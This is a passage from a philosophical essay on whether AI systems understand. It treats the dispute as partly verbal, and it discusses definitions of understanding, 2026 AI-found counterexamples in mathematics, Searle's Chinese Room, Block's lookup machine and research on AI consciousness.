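PG is the passing grade, with a suggested value of 0.7. RID is the highest acceptable rate of ridiculous answers, which might be 0.001. "I don't know" is a good answer to an open problem but a terrible answer to 1 + 1. The scope also matters, since nobody would use the same questions to decide whether a tenth grader and a Fields Medal-winning mathematician understand arithmetic.

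In 2024, Leyton-Brown and Shoham judged that language models met this standard only in very narrow scopes, such as the capitals of countries. Those models are now long out of date, but the definition doesn't depend on them.

To check the second condition, a system would have to answer about 3,000 random questions without a ridiculous answer before a tester could be 95% confident that its rate of ridiculous answers was below 0.001. Leyton-Brown and Shoham propose to reduce the number by asking for explanations, because a good explanation shows how to answer many similar questions. This shortcut assumes that a system will follow its own explanations, but GPT-4o explained the ABAB rhyme scheme and still produced words that don't rhyme.

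The subscript gambit can now separate two senses of "understand". A system understands₁ haikus if it meets Leyton-Brown and Shoham's conditions, with a passing grade of 0.7 and a limit of 0.001. It understands₂ haikus if it can define them correctly and its remaining mistakes are of a kind that people make. Suppose that a model and a student who is learning English each answer the same 1,000 questions, which make up the whole scope. A wrong answer gets 0.1 unless it is ridiculous. (These numbers are invented.)

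| | Model | Student |
|---|---|---|
| Questions about the definition | 100 of 100 right | 100 of 100 right |
| Questions about poems | 800 of 900 right | 500 of 900 right |
| Mistakes | No pattern: accepts a poem about frogs and rejects one about rain with the same syllable counts | Always counts "walked" and similar words as having an extra syllable |
| Average score | 0.91 | 0.64 |
| Ridiculous answers | None | None |
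| Understands₁ haikus | Yes | No |
| Understands₂ haikus | No | Yes |

A teacher could fix most of the student's mistakes in five minutes, but not the model's. Someone who needed a thousand poems sorted by tomorrow would still be better off using the model. Two people who had seen the whole table could agree on all this and still argue about whether the student or the model really understands haikus, but they would be arguing about the word "understands".

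Whether a model counts as understanding can also depend on where we set the limit for ridiculous answers. Suppose two of the model's 100 mistakes were ridiculous, such as accepting a shopping list as a haiku. Its average would hardly change, but its rate of ridiculous answers would now be 0.002, so it would no longer understand₁ haikus. If we raised the limit to 0.005, it would understand₁ them again. Leyton-Brown and Shoham suggest choosing the limit by deciding how many questions the system should get through without a ridiculous answer. For a 95% chance of getting through 100 questions, the rate has to be about 0.0005, and for 1,000 questions it has to be ten times lower. This is sensible, but the right number of questions depends on what the system is for. Someone who wants a model to write greeting cards and someone who wants one to check prescriptions can choose different limits without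 disagreeing about any model.

But if the two people have seen only the model's perfect score on the definitions, they disagree about new cases. One expects the model to do about as well on the poems, and the other expects it to do much worse. Its answers to the 900 questions about poems will show who is right. Mancoridis and colleagues ran essentially this experiment, and with the models of the time, the first person would have been wrong.

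### Two conjectures that AI disproved

The first of the 2026 results answers a question that Paul Erdős asked in 1946. If you place n points in a plane, how many pairs of them can be exactly one unit apart? Erdős showed that a square grid, suitably scaled, gives slightly more than n pairs. He conjectured that no arrangement does much better, meaning that the number of pairs grows no faster than n^(1+o(1)), where o(1) is an amount that shrinks toward zero as n grows. In May 2026, an internal OpenAI model proved him wrong by showing that there is a fixed ε > 0 and arbitrarily large sets of points with at least

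n^(1+ε)

such pairs. Alon, Bloom and colleagues (2026), in *Remarks on the disproof of the unit distance conjecture*, checked the proof, simplified it and added comments by each of the nine mathematicians.

Erdős's grid consists of numbers of the form a + bi, where a and b are whole numbers. To get more unit distances, he kept this number system and used more and more primes. The model instead kept a fixed set of primes and moved through an infinite series of larger number systems. The numbers in each system form a lattice in a space of many dimensions. Some lattice points have absolute value 1 in every coordinate. Adding one of these to another point moves it by one unit in each coordinate, so the old and new positions are one unit apart when the lattice is flattened onto a plane. The model proved that there are enough such points to produce more unit distances than the grid.

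The second result concerns polynomial maps from three complex numbers to three others. According to the Jacobian conjecture, if a certain determinant calculated from such a map is a nonzero constant, so that the map can be reversed near every point, then the map can be reversed as a whole. On July 20, 2026, the mathematician Levent Alpöge announced a counterexample. *Formal Verification of an Explicit Counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture* (Ramos, Hulak and de Queiroz, 2026) reports that Akhil Mathew had prompted the question and that Claude Fable had done work that led to the map.

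The determinant of the new map is always −2, yet the map sends three points, (1, −3/2, 13/2), (−1, 3/2, 13/2) and (0, 0, −1/4), to the same point, (−1/4, 0, 0), so it can't be reversed. Anyone who knows some algebra can check this in a few minutes, but finding the map was much harder. Terence Tao calculated in *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (What's new, 2026) that 1,299 coefficients of the determinant had to vanish, while a typical polynomial of the same degree has only 120 coefficients to adjust. He thinks brute force would have been highly unlikely to find the map. The conjecture is still open for maps of two variables.

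### Mathematicians who accept the results

The nine mathematicians agree that the unit distance proof is correct, and several praise it, but they draw different conclusions about the model that found it. Arul Shankar calls the proof very "human" and writes that current models are "capable of having original ingenious ideas". In its written working, the model tries many approaches quickly, then develops the crucial one methodically.

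Melanie Matchett Wood is more cautious. She believes a similar group of experts would have found a counterexample if they had looked for one a month earlier and spent as long on it as they later spent on the model's solution. She also points out that the result doesn't show how often AI has claimed a proof and been wrong.

Jacob Tsimerman had tried to construct a counterexample himself and failed. He had thought of letting the number systems grow, but found the idea intimidating. He suspects AI has an advantage because it can keep going longer and "in more treacherous waters" without being overwhelmed.

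Tao comes closest to denying that models understand. In *Kepler, Newton, and the true nature of mathematical discovery*, an interview from early 2026, before either result, Patel asked him whether a model that solves a problem improves its own understanding of mathematics. Tao said it doesn't: "You run a new session and it's forgotten what it just did." He distinguished cleverness from intelligence, which he admitted is hard to define. He said that two people working on a problem try something, see why it fails, and build on the part that worked. He thought AI could imitate this a little but relied much more on trial and error.

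Many mathematicians shared his reservations at the time. The Stanford Daily's *'Like space aliens landing'* (2026) reports a rough consensus at a symposium shortly before the unit distance result that understanding why a proof works, defining the right concepts and deciding which questions matter remained human tasks.

Collas (2026) quotes a different kind of argument from the mathematician William Thurston, who remarked that "what we are producing is human understanding". If this is the purpose of mathematics, a proof that no person can follow falls short of it, however good the machine that wrote it. Shankar could agree completely, because this argument is about what mathematicians want and doesn't contradict anything he says about the model.

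### The dispute without "understand"

Now bar "understand", "insight", "intelligence" and "reasoning". Some mathematicians already do this. The author of *Calabi-Yau at 50* (2026) leaves the meaning of "reasoning" to the philosophers and goes on to discuss what has changed in practice. At least four claims remain that mathematicians who accept the proofs could still dispute:

| Claim without the barred words | How to measure it | Results so far |
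|---|---|---|
| The system can explain which steps of its proof are new and why they work | Have experts grade its explanations and ask follow-up questions | Experts have graded written solutions |
| It can use the idea again on related problems | Compare its results with and without the earlier proof | No controlled comparison of this kind seems to exist for these two results |
| It chooses questions and definitions that turn out to be fruitful | See whether mathematicians take them up, without knowing where they came from | None, and it could take decades |
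| It notices its own errors | Plant errors in proofs, or compare its confidence with referees' verdicts | Tao's informal impressions |

The best test of written solutions is First Proof, which Tao (2026) describes in *Mathematics in the age of AI*. Mathematicians contribute research problems that they have solved but never posted online, and expert referees grade the answers for both correctness and exposition. In the second batch, which used models available in late May 2026, seven of the ten problems received a passing solution from at least one of four AI systems. But Tao finds that AI-written proofs often explain trivial steps at too much length and interesting ones too briefly.

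Tao also suggests that authors should publish a result only if they can give a clear, expert-level talk about it. He means human authors, but mathematicians could give models the same test. Models would probably do better on it than their written proofs suggest, because Tao has learned from them. In *A digestion of unit distance constructions*, he discloses that AI tools summarized the arguments for him and explained some of the basic number theory.

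In *Jacobian Conjecture*, Zepeda-Rodriguez, Kreinovich and Nguyen complain that the AI gave only the map that serves as the counterexample, with no explanation for it. They explain which terms appear in the map but leave the coefficients as an open problem. Tao's post derives the whole map. A typical cubic polynomial is the product of three linear factors, so there are three ways to split it into a linear factor and a quadratic one. Multiplying the two factors therefore sends three pairs to the same product, and with some further restrictions this map becomes the counterexample. Even so, Tao says that he has no completely satisfactory explanation for one step. A standard that disqualified a system for a gap in its explanation would also disqualify Tao.

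People have already reused the idea. In the version that Alon and colleagues wrote up, the exponent exceeds 1 by only about 6 × 10⁻³⁸. Sawin (2026), in *An explicit lower bound for the unit distance problem*, raised the exponent to 1.014. He also looked at two related problems and explained why the method runs into serious obstacles on both.

Tests of models have to separate using an idea from remembering it. A couple of days after the Jacobian result, Cook (2026, *Locally everywhere does not imply everywhere*) asked Claude what mathematicians had believed before the counterexample. Claude replied that no counterexample had been found. This illustrates Tao's point about memory, but a mathematician who had missed the news would have said the same, and could have used the result after reading the paper. Giving a model the paper and a related problem would test whether it can use the result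 without requiring it to remember it.

**Choosing questions.** People had posed both conjectures decades before AI refuted them. *The Siren Call of Silicon Leviathan* (2026) reports that Tsimerman, who received a Fields Medal in July 2026, has imagined an oracle that could settle any statement but couldn't make definitions. Mathematicians would spend their time asking it questions, which he says would be very different from mathematics today. He seems to think AI can go further than such an oracle, since he expects it to be better than mathematicians at mathematics within two years. Gowers, another of the nine, guesses that AI will soon be good at definitions and questions too. Nobody can check this quickly, because mathematicians may need years to discover whether a definition is useful.

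**Noticing errors.** Tao told Patel that he and a model sometimes caught each other's mistakes, and that it was "about a tie". He added that when people ran AI systematically on lists of Erdős's open problems, it solved only 1 or 2%. That rate doesn't show whether a system detects its own errors. A system that solves two problems in a hundred would be very useful if it marked the other 98 as unsolved, but would waste everyone's time if it presented a hundred proofs. Proof-checking programs now catch many of these errors, so this ability matters less than it did when referees had to find every mistake themselves.

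### Forecasts and thresholds

Each of these claims is a forecast until the results are known. After that, deciding whether the results are good enough for "understands" means choosing a threshold.

Skeptics have most often predicted that AI will succeed in mathematics only where known techniques are enough. Schneier on Security's *No, AI Doesn't Mean the End of Mathematics* attributes the Jacobian counterexample to a search guided by learned intuition, and describes the unit distance result as a new use of known techniques. This is reasonable, but most human mathematics also uses known techniques, so this description needs a way to measure how new a proof is.

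Gowers offers one. Imagine giving an expert the shortest series of hints that would be enough to reconstruct a proof. If the hints take k bits and the expert then needs time t, the difficulty of the proof is roughly

2^k + t

The first term is included because an expert without the hints could try every possible series of that length. For the unit distance problem, the first hint might be to look for a counterexample. This hint takes one bit to state, but it was worth more than that because nearly everyone believed the conjecture. A later hint might be to try number systems of increasing size while keeping the primes bounded. Gowers suspects that the whole series is fairly short, and that Larry Guth and Nets Katz's solution of the distinct distances problem, a human proof from the same area, would need a much longer one.

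Gowers was relieved that the model had disproved the conjecture rather than proved it, because he could imagine a computer getting lucky with a counterexample. In May, he predicted that AI would soon solve problems that nobody could dismiss as easier than expected. The Next Web's *The AI maths breakthroughs everyone quotes are counterexamples, not proofs* reports that he returned to the difference between counterexamples and proofs in August, while acknowledging that models can also prove hard things. AI has proved theorems since May, so any forecast that it would only ever find counterexamples was wrong.

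*From Solvers to Research* (2026) describes a harder test proposed by Peter Sarnak. A theorem prover would have to decide the Ramanujan conjecture, a result in number theory proved in the 1970s, from its elementary statement and without outside data or theory. If it succeeded, nobody could say that it had merely combined techniques from the literature. The same survey gives a reason not to be too confident that a prover would fail. In December 2025, the mathematician Hugo Duminil-Copin described AI as useful mainly for writing and transcription, but by the following August he reported that the leading models surpassed him on some tasks.

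Even if these measurements existed and everyone accepted them, Shankar and Tao could still use the word "understand" differently. Gowers thinks that any remaining difference between people and AI is almost certainly "quantitative rather than qualitative". If so, the measurements would show how long a hint a system needs, or what share of its errors it catches, but no number would mark the point at which understanding begins.

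It isn't clear that they would, because Tao's reasons were mostly about abilities. If a model kept what it learned from one problem and built on it in the next, he would lose the main reason he gave Patel for saying that its understanding hadn't progressed. Shankar's praise rests on a single proof, and he wouldn't have to withdraw it if the model forgot the proof the next day. Memory therefore passes only half of Chalmers's check. Their difference looks partly verbal, and if they also have a real disagreement, it is about how much a model can build on its own work.

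First Proof shows how easily people can assume a threshold without noticing. Seven of its ten problems were each solved by at least one of four systems. That matches Leyton-Brown and Shoham's suggested passing grade, but it isn't the score of any one system. Ten problems are also far too few to show that ridiculous answers are rarer than one in a thousand. People who want to say that AI understands research mathematics and people who want to deny it can both quote the result accurately.

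The argument about keystones also applies to proofs. If a person had disproved the unit distance conjecture, we would assume they could do the exercises in a first course on number fields, just as we assume that someone who can explain a rhyme scheme can write four lines in it. Both inferences rest on experience with people, so for a model each is a forecast, like LeCun's forecast that success in mathematics won't carry over to tasks in a kitchen. The forecast about number fields is probably correct for the leading models of 2026. Anyone with access to the model that found the proof could check by giving it a few thousand elementary questions and counting the ridiculous answers.

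## The Chinese Room and the perfect chatbot: whether consciousness is the issue

Suppose the model answered those few thousand questions perfectly, along with every other question anyone could think of. The philosopher John Searle argued in *Minds, Brains, and Programs* (1980), decades before large language models, that such a system might still understand nothing. He was responding to claims about a program that Roger Schank and his colleagues at Yale had written to answer questions about simple stories. In one story, a man orders a hamburger, finds it burned to a crisp and storms out without paying. Such a program could say that he didn't eat the hamburger, although this isn't stated in the story.

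Some AI researchers believed that programs like Schank's literally understood the stories they processed. By the mid-1990s, philosophers and scientists had published well over 100 articles on Searle's argument that they didn't. If that argument is about more than the word "understand", the most likely other subject is consciousness.

### The man in the room

Searle, who knew no Chinese, imagines himself locked in a room with three batches of Chinese writing and some rules in English. He uses the rules to match symbols by shape alone and work out which ones to hand back. He doesn't know that the people outside call the batches a script, a story and questions, and the symbols he hands back answers. They also give him stories in English, and he answers questions about those in the ordinary way. Eventually the rules become so good that nobody outside can tell his Chinese answers from a native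 speaker's.

Searle says that he would understand the English stories but not a word of the Chinese ones. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Chinese Room Argument* sums up his reasoning roughly as follows:

1. If "strong AI" is true, there is a program for Chinese such that anything that runs it comes to understand Chinese.
2. Searle could run that program without coming to understand Chinese.
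3. Therefore, strong AI is false.

Searle accepts that machines can think, since he considers brains to be machines, but he denies that running a program, whatever the program is, could be enough for thought by itself. This covers language models too, although the rules the man in the room follows would then consist of arithmetic. A model with 70 billion weights needs roughly 140 billion multiplications and additions for each token. At one a second, the man would take about 4,400 years to produce one token.

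Several critics think this slowness misleads us. Paul and Patricia Churchland compare Searle to someone who waves a magnet in a dark room, sees no light, and concludes that light can't be electromagnetic waves. The magnet produces waves, but they are far too slow for anyone to see. Similarly, we may fail to recognize understanding that takes thousands of years. The philosopher Tim Maudlin replies that slowness doesn't prevent a system from thinking, and this seems right. If we met aliens who thought a thousand times faster than we do, we wouldn't conclude that we had never understood our own languages. So the room's slowness may explain why people share Searle's intuition, but it doesn't show whether the intuition is correct.

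### The systems reply

According to the systems reply, which Searle associates with Berkeley, the man doesn't understand Chinese but the whole system does. The man is only one part of that system, which also includes the rules, the stores of symbols and the scratch paper he works on.

Searle answers that the man could memorize the rules, do all the calculations in his head, and work outdoors. The whole system would then be inside him, and he still wouldn't understand Chinese, so Searle concludes that the system wouldn't either.

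This doesn't follow. The philosopher Jack Copeland points out that parts of our brains may solve the equations we need to catch a ball, though most of us couldn't solve them. In *Comments on Searle's "Minds, Brains and Programs"* (1980), the computer scientist John McCarthy calls the man Mr. Hyde and the process he carries out in his head Dr. Jekyll. Everyone agrees that Hyde doesn't understand Chinese. McCarthy thinks Jekyll does, if the process meets certain other conditions.

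The philosopher David Cole makes this easier to imagine by changing the questions. Suppose someone asks in Chinese, "How tall are you?" or "What did you have for breakfast?" The answers wouldn't describe Searle, and his memories and opinions wouldn't affect them. If the same program also answered in Korean, the Korean answers might describe a third person, who denied knowing any Chinese. Cole concludes that if running the program produced any understanding, it would belong to someone other than Searle.

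Searle complained that defenders of the systems reply assume there is understanding somewhere without showing it. McCarthy's Jekyll example and Cole's breakfast example don't show it either, only that the man's ignorance doesn't settle the question. Searle also objected that by his critics' standards his stomach would understand things, since it can be described as processing information. This objection seems less worrying, because a stomach, unlike the room, can't hold a conversation.

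### The dispute without "understand"

Searle expected people to say his argument was only about words. He complained of "fancy footwork" by critics who told him that understanding comes in degrees, and that whether something understands is often a matter for decision. He accepted both points but replied that he needed only clear cases, such as his own total ignorance of Chinese. He also said that if "understand" meant only what it means when we say an automatic door understands instructions, the issue wouldn't be worth discussing. The psychologist Steven Pinker nevertheless thought Searle was "merely exploring facts about the English word *understand*".

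Pinker's diagnosis may fit Searle's disagreement with Schank. In 1978, Schank explained that by "understand" he meant that his program could build a chain of causes and effects representing what happened in a story. Searle could have accepted that it did this. If Schank was claiming nothing more, they were arguing about a word. (By 2015, Schank himself was saying that no computer can understand what you tell it.)

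Defenders of the systems reply usually want to claim more than Schank's definition does. Now bar "understand", "comprehend", "meaning", "semantics" and "know what it means". Both sides agree that the man can't say what the story is about, that his answers are good, and that he produces them by following rules. They could still disagree about at least three claims:

1. People answer questions about stories by running a program much like this one.
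2. Some states of the running system are about hamburgers.
3. Running the program produces an experience of following the story, though the man doesn't have it.

The first is a claim about psychology. Searle called it possible but saw no reason to believe it. Even if true, it wouldn't have changed his mind about computers. He imagined a man turning valves in a huge set of water pipes, arranged so that each connection matched a synapse in a Chinese speaker's brain. He thought neither the pipes nor the man would understand Chinese, even if they reproduced the formal pattern of the brain's activity exactly. The first claim therefore fails Chalmers's check, which requires that settling the claim either way would lead both sides to agree.

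Searle cared much more about the second claim, which concerns what philosophers call intentionality. Jerry Fodor and others replied that a robot's states could be about hamburgers if they had the right causal connections to hamburgers. Searle answered that a robot's camera would only send the man in the room more symbols. If we bar the word "about", as in the dispute over reference, both sides can agree on what the camera sends and what the robot does with it. But Searle also held that a state has intentionality of its own only if it could become conscious, which leads to the third claim.

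In 2010, Searle described his argument as showing that running a program is "not by itself sufficient for consciousness or intentionality". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy says the 1980 argument doesn't directly support this later claim about consciousness. The 1980 paper mentions consciousness once, when Searle allows that some other kind of chemistry might produce it, but he doesn't use consciousness as a premise. Nonzero is therefore mistaken in stating that the paper doesn't mention it.

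The later description still partly fits the thought experiment, because Searle asks what it would be like to be the man in the room and relies on the answer that the symbols would seem like "meaningless squiggles". This is evidence about the man's experience alone, so it supports Searle's conclusion about the whole system only if nothing else there could have experiences.

### Searle against Chalmers, and Searle against Dennett

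David Chalmers, whose method the preceding sections use, is also one of Searle's critics. He thinks the room could contain two minds, with one organization giving rise to the man's experiences and another to the experiences of a Chinese speaker. He and Searle agree that consciousness is real and that we can't define it by what a system does, but they disagree about whether running the right program would produce it.

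Chalmers supports his side with cases in which a brain gradually turns into a machine. Suppose a disease destroys Otto's neurons one by one, and surgeons replace each with a tiny device that Searle operates by radio from his room, following a program. Each device behaves exactly like the neuron it replaces, so the rest of Otto's brain works as before. Chalmers finds it implausible that Otto's experiences would disappear during the replacement. If he is right, a system run by a program can have experiences. Searle could reply that the devices copy only the pattern of Otto's brain activity, as the water pipes did.

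This is a substantive dispute about phenomenal consciousness. It may also be partly verbal, because Chalmers could decide that the system had no experiences and still say that it understood Chinese in some weaker sense.

If we bar "conscious", "experience", "feel", "aware" and "what it is like" from the argument over Otto, Searle and Chalmers can agree about every signal in his head. They can also agree that he will go on recognizing his friends, and that if someone asks how he is, he will say "I feel fine" exactly as he would have without the surgery. They then have nothing left to disagree about, but neither would accept that they had been arguing about a word. Both treat consciousness as a bedrock concept, so they would say that we had taken away the only words in which they could state their disagreement.

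Daniel Dennett would reject that excuse. He thinks Searle and Chalmers run out of words because there is no question left to ask. Someone who agrees with him should therefore call it a verbal dispute when two people agree on everything the room does and could do but still argue about whether it has experiences.

But Dennett didn't think his quarrel with Searle was only about words. In a 1995 exchange in The New York Review of Books, he wrote that they had "a deep disagreement about how to study the mind" and that one of them was "dead wrong". He accused Searle of relying on bedrock intuitions about consciousness, and expected the mystery to last until someone showed one of these intuitions to be false. According to Vallicella's *Searle, Dennett, Zombies*, Searle charged that on Dennett's view we are all zombies. Zombies here are imaginary beings that are physically just like people but have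 no experiences.

So Searle and Dennett disagree about whether any question remains once we know the room's functions. Chalmers recognizes disputes of this kind. He thinks his method reduces philosophical disputes to those that involve bedrock concepts and those about which concepts are bedrock, and he warns that both are as hard as any in philosophy. Anyone who wants to call the argument over the Chinese Room verbal therefore has to defend Dennett's view of consciousness first, rather than just count the meanings of "understand".

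### The perfect chatbot

Goldstein and Stanovsky (2024), in *Do Zombies Understand?*, avoid most of these complications by stipulating the facts. They imagine Z, a chatbot that runs on ordinary hardware and only performs mathematical operations on its input. Anyone can inspect its code, training data and weights. Z excels on every existing test of language and will excel on any future one, but it seems to have no subjective experience. The paper is structured like a choose-your-own-adventure book, so readers decide whether Z understands and turn to the section that matches their answer.

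Goldstein and Stanovsky give each answer its own definition:

- **Functional understanding.** A model functionally understands a task if it performs at least as well on it as a human expert.
- **Conscious understanding.** A model consciously understands a task if it functionally understands it and also has subjective experience.

Ana and Ben, who earlier argued about "heavier than", now disagree about Z. Both accept that Z passes every test and has no experiences, but Ana says it understands English and Ben says it doesn't. When they replace "understand" with "understand₁" for functional understanding and "understand₂" for conscious understanding, they agree that Z understands₁ English but doesn't understand₂ it.

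Ana and Ben look for something else to disagree about. They would trust Z's translation of a contract equally. Ana doesn't think Z enjoys poetry, and neither of them thinks Z would suffer if someone insulted it. If they agree on everything else of this kind, their dispute is entirely verbal. Goldstein and Stanovsky reach much the same conclusion. They set out to uncover a "terminological disagreement" and don't claim that either definition is the true one.

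The result is clear only because Ana and Ben accepted both stipulations. With a real chatbot, they would have to find out how well it does on new questions and whether it has any experiences, and they might disagree about either.

Goldstein and Stanovsky also make a much broader claim, that the question of consciousness underlies all discussion of whether language models understand. They cite Geoffrey Jefferson, a surgeon whom Turing quoted in 1950. Jefferson would not accept that a machine equaled a brain until it could write a sonnet "because of thoughts and emotions felt". They also cite Searle's 2010 statement, and both statements fit the claim well.

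Their evidence about Bender is much weaker. They quote a passage in which she and her colleagues say that people in conversation share common ground, have intentions and model each other's mental states, but the passage doesn't mention subjective experience. Bender and Koller also deny that their octopus understands, even though it gets lonely and so presumably has experiences. If Z turned out to be conscious, Bender would still want to know how it had connected words with anything outside language.

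People who judge models by their mistakes don't fit either. Someone who denied that GPT-4o understood rhyme because it couldn't rhyme was using something close to the functional definition and finding that GPT-4o didn't meet it.

### People who think Z is impossible

Some people would refuse to choose a section because they think that consciousness does something useful and that no system could pass every test without it. Goldstein and Stanovsky reply that this view is compatible with answering "no", because it also implies that understanding requires consciousness.

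That reply hides a disagreement. Suppose a company builds a chatbot that passes every test. Ben doesn't think success shows consciousness, so he says he has no idea whether the chatbot understands. Cara thinks nothing could do so well without experiences, so she concludes that the chatbot has them and understands. She gives the same answer as Ana, although she agrees with Ben about what "understand" means.

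Without using the word "understand", Cara and Ben still disagree about whether a system with no experiences could pass every test of language. This disagreement isn't about how to use a word, and it affects what each of them says about actual machines. If Ben came to share Cara's view, he would have to say that the chatbot understood, while Cara would lose her reason for saying so if she came to share his.

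It is hard to see how anyone could settle the question. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy observes that if experience never affects what a creature does, evolution could not have favored conscious people over zombies who behaved identically. This is awkward for anyone who thinks that consciousness is essential to understanding but has no effect on behavior. But it doesn't show that Cara is right, because experience might be useful to animals while machines achieve the same results in some other way.

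Progress in AI makes weaker versions of Cara's view harder to defend. Someone who thought that proving an important new theorem required consciousness must now either accept that some AI systems are conscious or give up the earlier belief. Cara doesn't face this choice yet, because no current model passes every test.

### A machine that looks everything up

Other people don't care whether Z has experiences but want to know how it produces its answers. The standard example is a machine that the philosopher Ned Block described in *Psychologism and Behaviorism* in 1981. (John McCarthy had mentioned the idea in passing in 1956.) Block's machine has to hold a typed conversation with a judge for an hour, and it works like this:

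1. Before the test, its builders list every possible one-hour conversation and keep those in which the machine's side sounds like an ordinary person.
2. When the judge types something, the machine finds a conversation on the list that begins with those words and sends the next line.
3. When the judge types again, it finds a conversation that begins with everything so far, and again sends the next line.

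The machine would sound intelligent for the full hour while only searching a list. Block concluded that whether a system is intelligent depends partly on how it produces its behavior, a view he called psychologism.

If Z worked like this, many people who had been ready to say it understood would change their minds. Goldstein and Stanovsky answer that Z can't work like this. People can produce infinitely many meaningful texts, but Z runs on finite hardware and can memorize only finitely many. Z would fail on the rest, which contradicts the stipulation that it passes every test.

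As it stands, this argument doesn't work. Block's test lasts an hour, and there are only so many things that two people can type in an hour. If they type 20,000 characters between them from a set of 100 symbols, the number of possible conversations is

100^20,000 = 10^40,000

which is finite. Making the test longer doesn't help. A judge who typed every day for eighty years would have a vastly greater number of possible conversations, but still a finite one. Tests of unlimited length would rule out the list, but they would rule out every other kind of Z too, since some texts are too long to fit in any finite memory. People can't cope with those texts either, so it would be unfair to hold them against Z.

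A better argument is that the observable universe, with roughly 10^80 atoms, could store no more than a tiny fraction of the list. Goldstein and Stanovsky stipulate that Z runs on physical hardware, so their conclusion is correct, even though infinity isn't the reason for it. Any Z that someone could build would have to compute most of its answers.

In a reply quoted in course notes on Podchaser, Block says that his machine only has to be logically possible, because he was attacking an analysis of what intelligence is. If intelligence were just the ability to give sensible answers, the machine would count as intelligent even if it needed an impossible amount of tape. *Behaviorism and psychologism*, a critique of Block's argument, accepts that the machine isn't intelligent but traces this to its linguistic behavior rather than its internal processes. For example, if the conversation continued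 after the hour was up, the machine would have nothing more to say.

Block and someone who judges only by behavior both know exactly how the machine works and what it would type. If they also agree about what would happen after the hour, they have little left to dispute without the word "intelligent". By Chalmers's standard, their argument about this machine looks mostly verbal.

The dispute over Z can be different, because having a model's weights isn't the same as knowing how it works. Suppose Dev thinks Z keeps track of who is where in a story, as Othello-GPT keeps track of the board, while Ana thinks it uses thousands of unrelated shortcuts that happen to cover every case. Both expect the same answers from Z. But if researchers changed the internal state that seems to record where the key is, Dev would expect all of Z's later answers to fit the new location, and Ana wouldn't. This is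 a substantive disagreement about internal representation, but it is part of their dispute over "understands" only if learning how Z worked would also change Ana's answer about whether it understands. If she cares only about performance, she has no reason to change it.

For people who do care about this, Nonzero defines understanding as processing information in broadly the way human brains do when people have the experience of understanding. A model can meet this definition without having the experience. Nonzero argues that language models already have some important elements of understanding in this sense, since they place words in a space where those with related meanings are close together. It also says that anyone who insists on consciousness has made their claim immune to counterargument. If that person accepts Nonzero's account of what happens inside the models, the remaining dispute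 is verbal.

### Whether understanding has its own experience

Goldstein and Stanovsky's second definition has a flaw that the Chinese Room brings out. Searle in his room answers questions in Chinese as well as a native speaker does, and he is conscious. He therefore meets both conditions for consciously understanding the task, although he is the standard example of someone who doesn't understand it. What he lacks is a particular experience:

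| | Answers as well as a native speaker | Is conscious | Has the experience of following the story |
|---|---|---|---|
| Native speaker | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Searle in the room | Yes | Yes | No |
| Chatbot Z | Yes | No, by stipulation | No |

The philosopher Galen Strawson argued in *Mental Reality* (1994) that there is an experience of understanding. He compares Jacques, who speaks only French, with Jack, who speaks only English, as they listen to the news in French. They hear the same sounds, but Strawson thinks it is obvious that their experiences differ, and that the difference lies in Jacques's experience of understanding.

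David Bourget argues in *The Role of Consciousness in Grasping and Understanding* (2017) that someone who has never seen any color may believe that ripe tomatoes are red without grasping the thought. He argues that this person lacks a kind of experience, and that an ability to draw the right inferences wouldn't make up for it. Terry Horgan draws a similar lesson from the Chinese Room, and Stevan Harnad says that even a robot whose symbols were connected to the world would lack the feeling of understanding.

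Critics such as Jesse Prinz and Michael Tye accept that Jack and Jacques have different experiences, but they see no need for an additional experience of understanding to explain the difference. They point to other differences instead. Jacques hears where one word ends and the next begins, and he may picture what the newsreader describes, repeat a phrase in his head or feel alarmed by the news.

This part of the dispute remains without the word "understand". Strawson and his critics disagree about whether Jacques's experience contains anything besides sounds, images, emotions and inner speech. Both sides can examine their own experience for evidence, but they report finding different things.

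Even if there is an experience of understanding, understanding might not require it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes an imaginary person who hears "What's the sum of 5 and 7?" and answers "12", but who has the experience of hearing and understanding a question about 10 and 14. If only the experience counted, this person would have understood the wrong question and answered the right one by luck. Yet they could get every sum right for the rest of their life. Followers of Ludwig Wittgenstein would say that the experience is irrelevant, since we teach people language by correcting what they say and do. Larry Hauser suggests, against Searle, that the man in the room might understand Chinese without being aware of it.

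Bourget's example of the tomatoes could lead to another verbal dispute. If he uses "grasp" for something more demanding than understanding a word, he needn't deny that people blind from birth understand the word "red". People who agree about what a blind person can infer, say and experience may disagree only about which of these to call "understanding".

### Evidence about consciousness in language models

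For those who think understanding requires experience, the question is whether language models have any. Asking them does not help much. In 2024, ChatGPT answered yes when someone asked whether it understood English words, but minutes later, when asked about Searle, it answered that it lacked genuine comprehension. Both replies resemble things people have written, and developers also train models in how to talk about themselves.

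Goldstein and Stanovsky recommend borrowing tests from neuroscience instead. Patrick Butlin, Robert Long and colleagues had already tried something similar in *Consciousness in Artificial Intelligence* (2023). From several scientific theories of consciousness, they derived 14 properties that a conscious system should have if one of the theories is right. According to global workspace theory, for example, information becomes conscious when a workspace with limited capacity broadcasts it to the rest of the system, so the researchers checked whether AI systems had such a workspace. They concluded that no system of the time was a strong candidate for consciousness, but that there were no obvious technical barriers to building one with these properties. A 2025 article by many of the same researchers, *Identifying Indicators of Consciousness in AI Systems*, develops the method further and treats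 the properties as evidence that makes consciousness more or less likely rather than as proof.

Other researchers have tested whether models can report on their own internal states. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2025), Jack Lindsey of Anthropic inserted the pattern of activity for a concept into a model while it was running, then asked whether it noticed anything unusual. At best, Claude Opus 4.1 detected and named the concept about 20% of the time. This is better evidence than an ordinary conversation, because the model couldn't have copied the answer from its training text. But a system might detect changes in its own activity without having any experiences.

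There is still no test that all sides accept, and better data may not produce one. Butlin, Long and colleagues assume, as a working hypothesis, that performing the right computations is enough for consciousness. Searle rejected that claim, and if a language model had all 14 properties, he could describe a set of water pipes that had them too. Chalmers could count the same result as evidence that the model has experiences. Dennett would ask whether the list of functions was complete, and if it was, he would see nothing further to look for.

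## Whether the word names something that rephrasing leaves out

Some people won't accept that a dispute about understanding is ever merely verbal. They may agree with an opponent about what a chatbot can do, how it works and whether it has experiences, and still insist that they disagree about what understanding is. To them, "understand₁" and "understand₂" are made-up labels, and the interesting question is which of the two, if either, refers to real understanding.

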